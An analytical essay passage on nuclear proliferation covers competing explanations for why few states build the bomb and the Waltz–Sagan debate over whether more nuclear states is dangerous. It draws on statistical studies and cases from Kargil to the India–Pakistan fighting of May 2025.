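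Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that security concerns usually underlie domestic politics and norms. For example, Argentina's new civilian government gave up the country's nuclear ambitions, but defeat by Britain in 1982 had helped bring that government to power. Farago also suggests that South Africa's leaders had a security motive for destroying their nuclear weapons, because they wanted to keep them out of untrustworthy hands when the apartheid regime fell. But counting fear of one's own successors as a security threat broadens the security model so much that it is hard to think of a nuclear decision that would count against it.

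The NPT could reduce demand differently under each model. If governments want security, the treaty lets neighbors hold back together and gives them some warning if one of them starts building a bomb. If domestic lobbies push for the bomb, it creates officials and campaigners with an interest in opposing them. If governments want prestige, the treaty can change what earns it. Sagan thinks it did, because the ambition in the 1960s was to join the "nuclear club" and by the 1990s it was to belong to the club of treaty members. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives most of the credit to a political climate that the United States created. On either view, policy was partly responsible for low demand, so low demand does not entirely compete with the other explanations.

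The political scientist Etel Solingen traces demand for nuclear weapons to economic policy. Banks, exporters and finance officials want access to foreign markets and capital, which a weapons program puts at risk. Leaders who rely on their support therefore tend to reject the bomb, while leaders whose supporters oppose opening up to the world economy are more willing to consider it. Solingen and Malnight (2023) report in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* that decisions since the 1970s to abandon nuclear weapons have closely accompanied decisions to embrace the global economy.

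South Korea complicates this account. Solingen and Malnight date Park Chung-hee's turn to the world economy to 1964, about six years before his weapons project began, so economic ambitions did not stop him from starting it. They may have made him more willing to stop under American pressure. But as Miller argues, a government that depends on trade is easier to hurt with sanctions. The pattern Solingen found could therefore be mainly due to fear of sanctions rather than the preferences of exporters and banks.

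Hymans's book *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) focuses on individual leaders. He argues that the consequences of building a bomb are too uncertain for leaders to weigh the advantages and disadvantages in the ordinary way, so the decision to build one comes from emotion. The leaders most likely to decide to build one are "oppositional nationalists", who see their nation as fundamentally opposed to a foreign enemy and at least its equal. They feel both fear and pride, and consider the bomb necessary. Few leaders think this way, which would explain why few states try to build a bomb.

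Hymans measures these attitudes partly by analyzing how leaders describe the outside world in major speeches. Among Australian prime ministers over about 30 years, two were close to the oppositional nationalist type. One, John Gorton, was the only one of these prime ministers who tried to get a bomb. The other, William McMahon, tried to stop him. Someone using this method to predict which leaders would seek a bomb would have been right about Gorton but wrong about McMahon.

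### Why the causes cannot simply be ranked

Demand affects how many projects begin, while difficulty and enforcement affect how many of them succeed, much like motive and opportunity in Monteiro and Debs's theory. A simple model shows why there may be no single way to divide the credit among these causes.

Suppose a project needs T years of work, and each year there is a chance h that something stops it, such as an air strike or sanctions. The probability that it gets through all T years and succeeds is (1 − h)^T. Greater difficulty raises T, and stronger enforcement raises h. The table uses Hymans's average durations for successful projects, which were about 7 years for those that began before 1970 and about 17 years for those that began after. The two values of h are invented.

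| Yearly chance of being stopped | Success over 7 years | Success over 17 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 42% |
| 10% | 48% | 17% |

If both the duration and the annual risk increase, the chance of success falls by 53 points, from 70 percent to 17 percent. If we count the longer duration first, difficulty accounts for 28 points (from 70 to 42) and enforcement for the other 25. If we count the higher risk first, enforcement accounts for 22 points (from 70 to 48) and difficulty for the other 31. Both results are correct, because the effect of a longer project depends on how risky each year is. Averaging them attributes about 30 points to difficulty and 24 to enforcement, but this is only a convention for dividing the drop between the two causes.

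The order in which the causes are counted matters much more if enforcement was very weak at first, as the early record suggests. All seven of Hymans's early projects succeeded, which would happen only about 8 percent of the time if each had a 70 percent chance. If h was instead zero before 1970 and 7 percent afterwards, the success rate would fall from 100 percent to 29 percent, close to the actual three in ten for later projects. Difficulty explains none of this fall if it is counted first, because a longer project still succeeds in the end when there is no risk of being stopped. It explains 31 of the 71 points if it is counted second.

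The model can include demand in the same way. If 20 governments start projects, each with a 70 percent chance of success, about 14 will get the bomb. If only ten start and their chance is 17 percent, fewer than two will. Lower demand accounts for seven of the roughly 12 fewer nuclear states if it is applied before the lower chance of success, but for fewer than two if it is applied after.

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. The model assumes that the risk is the same every year, that one year's luck does not affect the next, and that any project left alone for T years produces a bomb. It also assumes that T and h are independent, but export controls and the need for secrecy can lengthen a project, so part of T may be an effect of enforcement. A government that expects to fail may also decide not to start, which would look like low demand.

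The risk of attack is probably not constant either. In a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative, a rival watches a nuclear program and attacks only when a bomb seems imminent, so the risk is concentrated near the end of the project. In this model, delaying a program or monitoring it better can even encourage proliferation, the opposite of what the simple formula implies.

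### Predicting cases the models have not seen

With only ten acquisitions and dozens of proposed causes, some will match the history by chance. A harder test is to fit a statistical model to some of the cases and see whether it predicts the others. Bell (2016), in *Examining explanations for nuclear proliferation*, applied this and two other tests to 31 variables from earlier quantitative studies.

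Bell tested the models on unseen cases, a method called cross-validation. He also used extreme bounds analysis, which runs a model many times with different sets of control variables to see whether a result holds. His third method, random forests, repeatedly divides the data into groups to find the combinations of factors that best separate states that proliferate from those that do not. This method can detect a cause that matters only in certain circumstances, such as a rivalry that leads to a bomb program only in states with strong industry.

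In their reply to Bell, Solingen and Malnight write that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation across these tests. Some variables did better on the data used to fit the models, but predictions for other cases were poor. The models in the literature predicted little more than an extremely simple model could.

Bell cautions that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect, since the variable may work indirectly or researchers may have measured it badly. Prediction is also unusually hard because new programs are so rare. Someone who forecast that no country would start a program in any year would be right more than 99 percent of the time but would miss every new program.

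Solingen and Malnight agree with most of Bell's criticism but blame poor measures for part of the failure. Solingen's theory is about which political coalition governs, for example, but studies often test it using trade as a share of a country's economy, and South Korea traded little when Park adopted his outward-looking policy. Bell's 31 variables did not include the strength of such coalitions, so he did not test how well it predicts proliferation.

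Montgomery and Sagan (2009) had already made several of these complaints in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*. They wrote that researchers rarely checked whether their findings held when nuclear programs were dated differently, and often chose data and methods for convenience. Researchers also used poor measures of the nonproliferation regime and left out prestige and bureaucratic power, which are central to Sagan's norms and domestic politics models. A study that leaves these factors out may show that security threats matter, but not that they matter more than prestige or bureaucratic power.

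Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) suggests that the causes of proliferation have also changed over time. Kaplow builds each model on data from one period and tests it on others, moving the starting period gradually through the nuclear age. A model could therefore be right about the 1950s and still predict the 1990s badly. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate of the treaty's effect covers only 1970 to 2000, so it may not hold for other periods.

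People with detailed knowledge of individual countries seem to have done better. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of foreign governments' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80 percent of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but improved greatly in the 1960s, which he attributes to learning from early mistakes. *Long range subjective probability*, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, studied forecasts of up to 25 years and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting proliferation. Some of this success may come from correctly expecting little change, but the results still suggest that knowing a country's politics provides useful information missing from the standard datasets.

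Sagan's article also allows a rough test of his models, because he set out what each implied for the future. The security model implied that nuclear weapons would keep spreading, since American guarantees would become less reliable after the Cold War and each new nuclear state would alarm its neighbors. The norms model implied that states could avoid or at least delay this spread. In the 30 years since, only North Korea has joined the nuclear states, and neither South Korea nor Japan has followed it. This record fits the norms model better, but both countries kept their American guarantees, so it does not refute the view that security matters most.

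### Why the ability to build a bomb can encourage restraint

Many statistical studies examine only whether a state starts a program or gets a bomb. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, also include states that give up. They use a multistate model, which separately estimates how likely a state is to make each move between stages, including backwards, so the same factor can have different effects on starting a program, finishing it and abandoning it.

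They found that nuclear latency makes a state more likely to start a weapons program, to succeed in building a weapon, and to reverse course. The first two effects are unsurprising, because such a state already has much of the technology. They explain the third by arguing that the state gives up less by stopping, since it can restart more easily later. Levite describes similar behavior as "nuclear hedging", in which a government keeps the option of a bomb without building one.

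A study that only counts programs could miss these effects entirely. Suppose that states without latency have a 1 percent chance of starting a program each year, and those with a program have a 5 percent chance of stopping. In the long run, about one in six will have a program at any time. If latency doubles both chances, to 2 percent and 10 percent, the proportion is still one in six. Latency has had a large effect on what governments do, but the number of active programs is the same. (This example leaves out states that finish a bomb, which latency also makes more likely.)

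Mattiacci and Jones also found that the nonproliferation regime discourages states from starting programs and acquiring weapons, but makes states that already have programs less likely to abandon them. One possible reason is that the regime deters less committed governments, so those that go ahead are unusually determined. In that case, the regime might be changing which governments have programs without making any of them more reluctant to give them up.

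### What the timing rules out

The table compares three periods, using Hymans's list for the start of projects and Way and Weeks's dates for first weapons.

| | Before 1970 | 1970 to 1991 | Since 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects begun | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| First weapons | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Treaty and inspections | IAEA from 1957, no NPT in force | NPT, with inspections mainly of declared material | Nearly universal NPT, with wider inspection powers |
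| Export controls | Separate national rules | Nuclear Suppliers Group from 1975, with large gaps | Full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply from 1992 |
| Alliances and pressure | American guarantees, superpower cooperation from the mid-1960s | Guarantees, superpower cooperation, American sanctions laws from 1976 | American dominance, then renewed rivalry |
| Technology | Basic centrifuges developed by the 1960s | Within reach of more states | Within reach of most states, by Kemp's account |
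| Norms | Bomb often a source of prestige | Prestige declining | Bomb widely seen as illegitimate for new states |

The NPT cannot explain restraint before governments knew it was coming. Negotiations in the 1960s may have influenced some of them, but many capable states had shown no interest in a bomb well before that. Export controls and American sanctions laws also came too late to explain this early restraint. The main remaining explanations are low demand, alliances and the expected difficulty of the work. Difficulty must have worked mostly by discouraging governments from starting, since the early projects Hymans studied all succeeded.

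If most governments have never wanted a bomb, that constant lack of demand can explain why the number of nuclear states was always low, but not why it grew more slowly later. Hymans wrote in 2006 that the pace of proliferation had been essentially unchanged since the 1950s. By Way and Weeks's dates, this is roughly true up to 1991, but only one state has acquired nuclear weapons in the 35 years since. Either demand fell, or something else restrained it more effectively.

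The technology did not become harder, so that cannot explain the later slowdown. Weaker organizations, export controls and the need for secrecy remain possible explanations. Strict inspections came too late to explain the poor results of projects in the 1970s and 1980s, but the treaty could still have contributed in those years by making sanctions easier to organize or by reassuring neighbors.

Timing rules out fewer explanations for the period since 1991. The superpower cooperation of the Cold War cannot by itself explain restraint that outlasted the Soviet Union. But stricter inspections, tighter export controls, nearly universal membership and more open economies all arrived within a few years of one another, and many of the states most interested in a bomb had already built one or given up. Syria, the only country on Hymans's list to begin a project in this period, had a largely state-run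 economy and did not depend on the United States for protection. Under both Solingen's theory and Miller's, such a state is likely to seek a bomb, so the case does not help to choose between them.

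## The Waltz–Sagan debate on whether more nuclear states is dangerous

Keeping the number of nuclear states low was an achievement only if a larger number would have made the world more dangerous. Most governments assume it would have, but the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that nuclear weapons prevent wars and that the United States tried too hard to stop other countries from getting them. If he was right, the NPT may have allowed some conventional wars that nuclear weapons would have prevented.

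Waltz's best-known critic is Scott Sagan, who also proposed the three models of why governments build nuclear weapons. Sagan argues in *More Will Be Worse*, his chapter in their joint book, that Waltz describes what sensible states would do with a bomb, while in practice the armed forces that look after the weapons have their own habits and interests.

Even on Waltz's view, the treaty could count as a partial success if it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. He preferred gradual spread to none, but he also preferred it to rapid spread, because governments need time to get used to nuclear neighbors. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and expected that there would someday be ten, twelve or eighteen, but there are now nine.

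### Waltz's argument

Waltz begins by distinguishing defense from deterrence. Defense makes an attack hard to win, while deterrence threatens so much damage in return that even a successful attack would not be worthwhile. Before 1945, governments often went to war believing that even defeat would bring limited damage. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s partly because they expected an easy victory. A government that attacks a nuclear state cannot count on limited damage, because its enemy can destroy its cities without first defeating its army.

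The size of the possible loss means that even a small chance of retaliation should deter. Suppose an attack gains 1 point if the victim does not retaliate and loses L points if it does, and that the chance of retaliation is p. On average the attack pays only if (1 − p) is greater than p × L, which means that p must be below 1/(1 + L). If L is 2, as it might be in a conventional war, the attack pays unless the chance of retaliation is at least a third. If L is 100, a chance of about 1 percent is enough to make it a bad bet. (These numbers are invented.)

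Waltz uses the same reasoning to argue that nuclear threats can deter even when carrying them out would be irrational. The familiar objection is that a country that has suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities and may provoke further strikes, so a ruthless attacker might expect no retaliation. Waltz replies that no government would risk its own cities on that expectation.

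Waltz also argues that small forces are enough to deter an attack. A new nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies believe it has more. To disarm it, an attacker would have to know how many weapons there were, where they all were, and that nobody would move or fire them first. In 1962, American air commanders would promise only that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90 percent of them. Waltz asks whether Libya would attack Israel's nuclear weapons if two surviving bombs might then fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

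The arithmetic supports Waltz if each weapon's chance of survival is independent of the others'. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten weapons would then have only about a 35 percent chance of destroying all of them.

He also expects new nuclear states to be careful. Rulers want to have a country left to rule, and weak states have more to fear from retaliation than strong ones. Waltz points out that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, often cited as irrational leaders, both backed down when their rule was at risk. He thinks very unstable governments are unlikely to complete a long weapons project. If one did, he doesn't see why rivals in a coup or civil war would use the bomb, since they would have no obvious target.

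If deterrence failed, Waltz expected a few nuclear explosions to sober everyone and end the fighting quickly. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon*, a review of his book with Sagan, describes this as a world of safety nets beneath safety nets. Waltz accepted that nuclear states could still fight over disputed territory. He wrote that deterrence does not cover such territory, because nobody believes a country would risk destruction for land that is not clearly its own.

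Waltz also credited the long peace after 1945 as much to there being only two great powers as to nuclear weapons. Two rivals can judge each other's strength more easily than they can judge a shifting set of alliances. That two-power world ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the great powers have still not fought one another directly, which suggests that nuclear weapons may be enough by themselves to keep the peace. However, Waltz also relied on Washington and Moscow to issue warnings and take control if a small state used a bomb, and they are less able to do that together now.

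### Sagan on soldiers and preventive war

Sagan draws on organization theory, the study of how large institutions make decisions. An organization cannot examine every option, so it relies on routines and often accepts the first solution that seems good enough. Its departments also compete for money and influence. The armed forces may therefore harm the country even when everyone involved means well.

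Sagan writes that deterrence works only if no state attacks its rival while the rival is still building a bomb, both sides have weapons that can survive a first strike, and nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without authority. He tests all three conditions mainly on the United States because its armed forces were professional and under firm civilian control. If they had trouble meeting them, he expects other countries to have more.

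Sagan argues that military officers tend to favor preventive war, an attack on a rival before it becomes too strong. He says they are more inclined than civilians to think that war will come sooner or later, their training favors taking the initiative, and they do not have to govern the defeated country. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, warned that the United States would soon have to consider general war or entrust its survival to the Soviet leaders. In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of weapons. President Eisenhower rejected preventive war. In June 1954 he had asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster from the Elbe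 to Vladivostok.

The same disagreement came up over China's bomb. In the early 1960s, the Joint Chiefs proposed attacking China's nuclear sites and recommended considering the use of nuclear weapons. Officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations asked Soviet leaders whether they would join an attack or at least not oppose it, and gave up the idea when they refused. In 1969 the Soviet air force practiced bombing targets built to look like Chinese nuclear facilities, but Soviet leaders did not approve an attack.

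There is good evidence that senior officers often wanted preventive war, but civilian leaders refused each time. Sagan notes that some civilians also called for it in the early Cold War, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann. Waltz doubted that soldiers were more reckless than civilians, because generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like.

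The later record supports part of each argument. The Israeli strikes on Iraq and Syria, and the Israeli and American bombing of Iran in 2025, show that preventive attack is a real danger for a state that seeks a bomb, as Sagan warned. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom*, also found that the path to nuclear weapons is often violent. But elected leaders ordered these attacks, so they do not show that military bias was the cause. None of the targets had a bomb, and no government has tried to disarm a known nuclear state. This is consistent with Waltz's view that an attack on a state that might already have one was hard to imagine.

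Waltz also predicted that a preventive attack would rarely achieve much, because the victim could start again more secretly. He was largely right about Iraq, whose secret weapons project began after Israel's attack. But Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor.

### Whether the weapons would survive an attack

Waltz thought states would protect their nuclear forces because it was plainly in their interest. Sagan replied that shelters and camouflage compete for money with the missiles and aircraft that officers prefer. He added that armed forces resist new kinds of work and may not notice a weakness until an enemy exploits it.

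Under the American plan for nuclear war in the 1950s, bombers would have flown to overseas bases that a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed this out, but the bomber command resisted changing the plan until the analysts appealed to senior air force leaders. The navy's leaders did not want missile submarines, which became the safest part of the American arsenal, and submarine officers thought their job was to sink ships.

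China took even longer. It tested a bomb in 1964 but did not have a force that could reliably survive an attack until the early 1980s. Political turmoil and technical problems caused part of the delay, but Sagan thinks military preferences also contributed. The officers in charge of the missiles kept asking for more of them and did little to hide the ones they had until Mao approved better concealment in 1975.

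These delays weaken Waltz's claim that making a force secure is easy. They do less to weaken his claim that small, imperfect forces deter, because nobody attacked China's arsenal during those years. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, when China had very few weapons, but did not carry it out.

The calculation for ten hidden weapons assumes that an attacker has to find each one separately, but Sagan's examples suggest that routines can give away all of them at once. If that happens, ten weapons are not much safer than one. The Soviet Union built the same triple fences and the same wide curves in the access roads at its missile silos, which helped American analysts find them. In June 1967 Egypt flew defensive patrols around dawn and always ended them at 7:30, so Israel attacked at 7:45, when the planes had landed and the crews were at breakfast. Egypt had about twice as many combat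 aircraft as Israel and lost most of its air force within hours.

Egypt's aircraft were easy to find because they were standing on runways, but an attacker would still have to be sure it had found every nuclear weapon. Waltz's argument depends more on the attacker's doubt about this than on how well the defender has actually protected its weapons. The argument is weakest when an attacker wrongly feels certain, as governments sometimes do before a war.

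### Accidents and false alarms

Sagan's explanation of accidents builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argues that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that give operators little time to correct a mistake. A nuclear arsenal ready for immediate launch has both features. Extra safety devices can make accidents more likely by adding interactions that nobody foresaw. People also hide mistakes to avoid blame, so the organization learns less from its errors. The table gives some of Sagan's cases.

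| Time and place | What happened | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962, California | During the Cuban missile crisis, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine test missiles and then fired a tenth, without a warhead, on a test scheduled earlier | Soviet leaders might have taken the test for an attack |
| October 1962, Montana | Officers altered their missiles so that they could launch them on their own | An unauthorized launch |
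| 28 October 1962, air defense command | A radar operator ran a tape of a simulated attack, and the command heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa | American retaliation for an attack that had not happened |
| 1960s, Greenland | A bomber carrying nuclear weapons circled the radar station at Thule, to report whether an attack had destroyed it | An accidental explosion there would have looked like the attack it was watching for |
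| January 1991, Iraq | American bombs set off a huge explosion in an ammunition bunker near Basra | Iraqi officers had orders to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they thought Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack |

In January 1968 a bomber on the Greenland mission crashed near Thule. The ordinary explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. After the Basra explosion, both the Soviet Union and Israel asked the United States whether it had used a nuclear weapon.

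Waltz replies that every nuclear state has had a period of crude weapons and bitter rivalries, and all of them kept control. He argues that governments have strong reasons to look after their weapons, since an accident could bring retaliation. Sagan thinks this confuses having a reason to be careful with being careful. Later investigators of the Montana case could learn little because somebody had altered the evidence.

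The incidents can be read as evidence of luck or of safety, depending on how much more would have had to go wrong to cause a disaster. Each involved a failure that nobody had planned for, and none led to a nuclear explosion. In the Tampa case, the command recognized the error only when the expected explosion did not happen, so the warning system had failed. But a president would still have had to order a war over one reported missile. The incidents show that Waltz was wrong to treat control of the weapons as an easy problem, though they are not enough to estimate how probable an accidental war was.

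Sagan expects new nuclear states to have more trouble with accidents and false alarms. They may not be able to afford good safety devices, and secrecy protects bad practices from criticism. United Nations inspectors thought Iraq's planned bomb was so unstable that a rifle bullet might set it off. Neighboring states also have little time to check a warning of attack. India and Pakistan have minutes, while the United States and the Soviet Union had hours in the early Cold War because their bombers had so far to fly.

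None of these states is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan thought the danger would stay mostly dormant while they kept their warheads apart from their missiles, a practice he wanted the United States and Russia to copy. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The accident fits Sagan's theory, and the calm response fits Waltz's. Pakistan might have found it harder to stay calm if the missile had landed during a crisis.

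### The argument over Iran

Waltz and Sagan debated Iran in person at Columbia University in February 2007, in an exchange transcribed in *A nuclear Iran*. Waltz said it does not matter who has nuclear weapons, because every state that has acquired them has behaved cautiously. Sagan answered that imperfect people in imperfect organizations, rather than states, control nuclear weapons. He also warned that people who expect deterrence to work have less reason to try to stop Iran, which makes an Iranian bomb more likely.

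Waltz (2012), in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, went further and argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would probably be the best outcome of the crisis. He blamed the region's instability on Israel's nuclear monopoly, which allowed Israel to attack potential rivals and gave them a reason to want a bomb. He thought Iran's leaders, like any others, wanted to survive and would not give up control of a weapon by handing it to terrorists. He also saw no reason to expect a regional arms race, since Israel's bomb had not caused one in the 1960s, when Israel was at war with many of its neighbors.

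The claim about an arms race is weaker than it looks. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all appear on Hymans's list of bomb projects. None had succeeded by the time Waltz wrote, partly because other governments had stopped several of the projects through the air strikes, sanctions and inspections that he considered unnecessary or harmful. The region's history is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if those governments stopped intervening.

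Sagan worries about who would control an Iranian bomb. After Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons in the 1980s, Iran developed its own chemical weapons, which its government seemed to regard as a deterrent. But the army and the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force loyal to the regime, both practiced using them to attack. If the Guards had nuclear weapons, the government might not fully control what they did with them.

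Later in 2012, Colin Kahl, a political scientist who had worked at the Pentagon, replied to Waltz in an exchange published as *Iran and the Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz 2012). Kahl argued that a nuclear Iran would mean more terrorism and some risk of nuclear war. Waltz answered that stability was worth more low-level conflict. Both expected more small conflicts, but they disagreed about how likely those conflicts were to escalate.

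The attacks on Iran in 2025 support Waltz's account of why a government might want a bomb, since the United States has not attacked North Korea, which has one. But at Columbia he claimed more broadly that nobody attacks a nuclear state in ways that threaten its "manifestly vital interests". In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months, although Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country. Waltz could have replied that Kursk was not vital to Russia's survival. That may be true, but if no territory counts as vital when a nuclear state loses it without using its weapons, no invasion could prove him wrong.

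### What the statistical studies found

If nuclear weapons prevent war, pairs of nuclear states should fight less than other pairs. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested this with data on all pairs of countries. He found that the odds of war fell steeply when both countries had nuclear weapons, but war and lesser disputes were more likely when only one did. Pairs of nuclear states also seemed to take more risks in minor disputes.

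The last result matches an older idea called the stability-instability paradox. If neither side thinks a small war will become nuclear, both may feel safer starting small wars.

*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) reports that the earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. A figure like that usually reflects a problem with the method. When an outcome never or almost never occurs in a small group, a standard statistical model can keep improving its fit by lowering the group's estimated risk towards zero, so the ratio of other groups' risk to that group's can become almost any large number.

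Bell and Miller used methods they considered more suitable and accounted for earlier conflict between the countries. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have minor clashes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more minor clashes but no more wars. They suggest that a state's interests widen after it gets the bomb, which brings it into more disputes.

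This finding gives little support to either Waltz or Sagan, because there are too few nuclear pairs to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose that similar pairs of states without nuclear weapons fought one war for every 2,000 years that a pair existed. The nuclear pairs existed for a combined 1,115 years between 1954 and 2010. At that rate, there would be a 57 percent chance of seeing no wars among them even if nuclear weapons made no difference.

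Countries in dangerous regions are more likely both to fight and to seek a bomb, so nuclear weapons can appear to cause conflict that would have happened anyway. To address this, Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, first estimated how likely each state was to acquire nuclear weapons, then used this estimate to separate the effect of the weapons from the reasons for building them. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing but had little effect on whether it fought. The result depends on a good instrumental variable, which is as hard to find here as in studies of the treaty.

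Experience with nuclear weapons may also matter. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that the target of a military challenge was more likely to respond with threats or force when the dispute involved a new nuclear state than when it involved one that had long had the bomb. This supports Waltz's view that states learn to live with nuclear weapons, and his preference for slow spread. It also supports Sagan, since the early years seem to be the most dangerous. But the states with the longest experience are also the largest powers, and there are too few nuclear states to clearly separate the effects of experience and power.

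The choice of comparison is a problem for nearly all of these studies. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, note that a study of all pairs of states gives Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. Their own yearly scores of each pair's conflict, which reflect its hostility and severity, show how uneven the record is.

| Pairs of states, 1954–2010 | Number of pairs | Average conflict score |
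|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 0.01 |
| One has nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 0.04 |
| Both have nuclear weapons | 44 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan only | 1 | 3.54 |

The correlation between nuclear weapons and conflict in the table doesn't show that the weapons cause conflict, because most countries without them have no reason to fight each other. General statements about nuclear pairs also mostly describe a few rivalries. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, and five account for about 86 percent of the total conflict score. India and Pakistan alone account for more than a quarter of it.

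Bailo and Goldsmith used a different method, synthetic control, to study three pairs of nuclear-armed countries: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each pair, they combined data from several other pairs to estimate how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons. They then compared this estimate with what happened after both countries had them. Only one of the three cases fitted the general prediction that conventional conflict would increase.

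Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data and found weaker evidence than there had seemed to be that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers left out indirect conflicts, in which a state fights its rival through others. They found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to have such conflicts. Some of the fighting that nuclear states avoided with each other may therefore have moved to other countries, as it did in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan during the Cold War.

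In the model in Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), conventional war becomes much less likely when at least one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, because any fighting might set off such a strike. If this is right, the benefits Waltz sees and the dangers Sagan sees partly have the same source. Secure, well-controlled arsenals make nuclear war less likely but do less to discourage conventional war, while arsenals that create a reason to strike first discourage both kinds of war but make any fighting that does break out more likely to turn nuclear.

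### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan offer the closest test of the debate because they are neighbors, bitter rivals and fairly new nuclear states. India tested five weapons in May 1998. Sagan recounts in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that Pakistan claimed six tests later that month, five to match those tests and one to answer India's 1974 explosion.

Within a year the two countries were fighting. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers, many posing as local militants, occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May and drove many of them out with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but did not send its forces across the line. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw the rest after meeting President Clinton in Washington. More than a thousand people died, passing the usual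 threshold for a war.

Waltz saw Kargil as an example of deterrence working within its limits. He had written in 1981 that nuclear threats do not protect disputed land, and Kashmir is disputed. He also doubted that Kargil deserved to be called a war. The fighting stayed in a small area and lasted about two months, whereas India and Pakistan had fought much larger wars in 1965 and 1971.

Sagan sees the Kargil conflict as evidence for his theory because it came from the kind of narrow military planning he had warned about. A few Pakistani generals planned the operation, and people still disagree about how much Sharif understood when he approved it. The planners seem to have believed that Pakistan's bomb would keep India from hitting back hard, so they used it as cover for an attack.

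The main disagreement is over why India held back, and Bailo and Goldsmith contrast two scholars' explanations. S. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders stayed behind the line mainly to win international support. Šumit Ganguly thinks world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an election and an angry public, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons did. He admits that no public statement proves this. Malik was directly involved, but officials may prefer to say that they were courting world opinion than that they were deterred. Both reasons could also have contributed.

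Kargil does count against Waltz's 2012 claim that India and Pakistan had both become more cautious since going nuclear. Pakistan's conduct in 1999 does not fit that description, though India's might.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it said militants used, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Over the next four days, the two countries attacked each other with missiles, artillery and large numbers of drones. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losing some.

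On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day. Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defense minister denied that it had met. President Trump announced a ceasefire that afternoon, though India said it had arranged the ceasefire directly with Pakistan.

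A supporter of Waltz can point out that the fighting ended within four days. Neither side sent ground forces across the border, and both at first described their attacks as limited. Despite their large armies and strong public anger, the two countries stopped well short of a war like the one they fought in 1971.

Someone who agrees with Sagan would point to how the fighting escalated. Pakistan could have mistaken an attack near its nuclear headquarters for an attempt to disarm it, whatever India intended. Missiles arrive within minutes and can often carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so neither side could be sure what was coming. American diplomacy also helped end both crises, and it may not be available or effective every time.

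The trend since 1999 is the best evidence for the pessimists. India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control at Kargil. In 2016 it announced raids just across the line, and in 2019 its aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. In 2025 it attacked Pakistan's Punjab province and major air bases. Waltz's exception for disputed land covers Kargil but not the attacks of 2019 and 2025. Indian leaders seem to have concluded that they can strike further into Pakistan without nuclear retaliation. So far they have been right, but each success may encourage them to take a larger risk, and neither government knows where the other's limit is.

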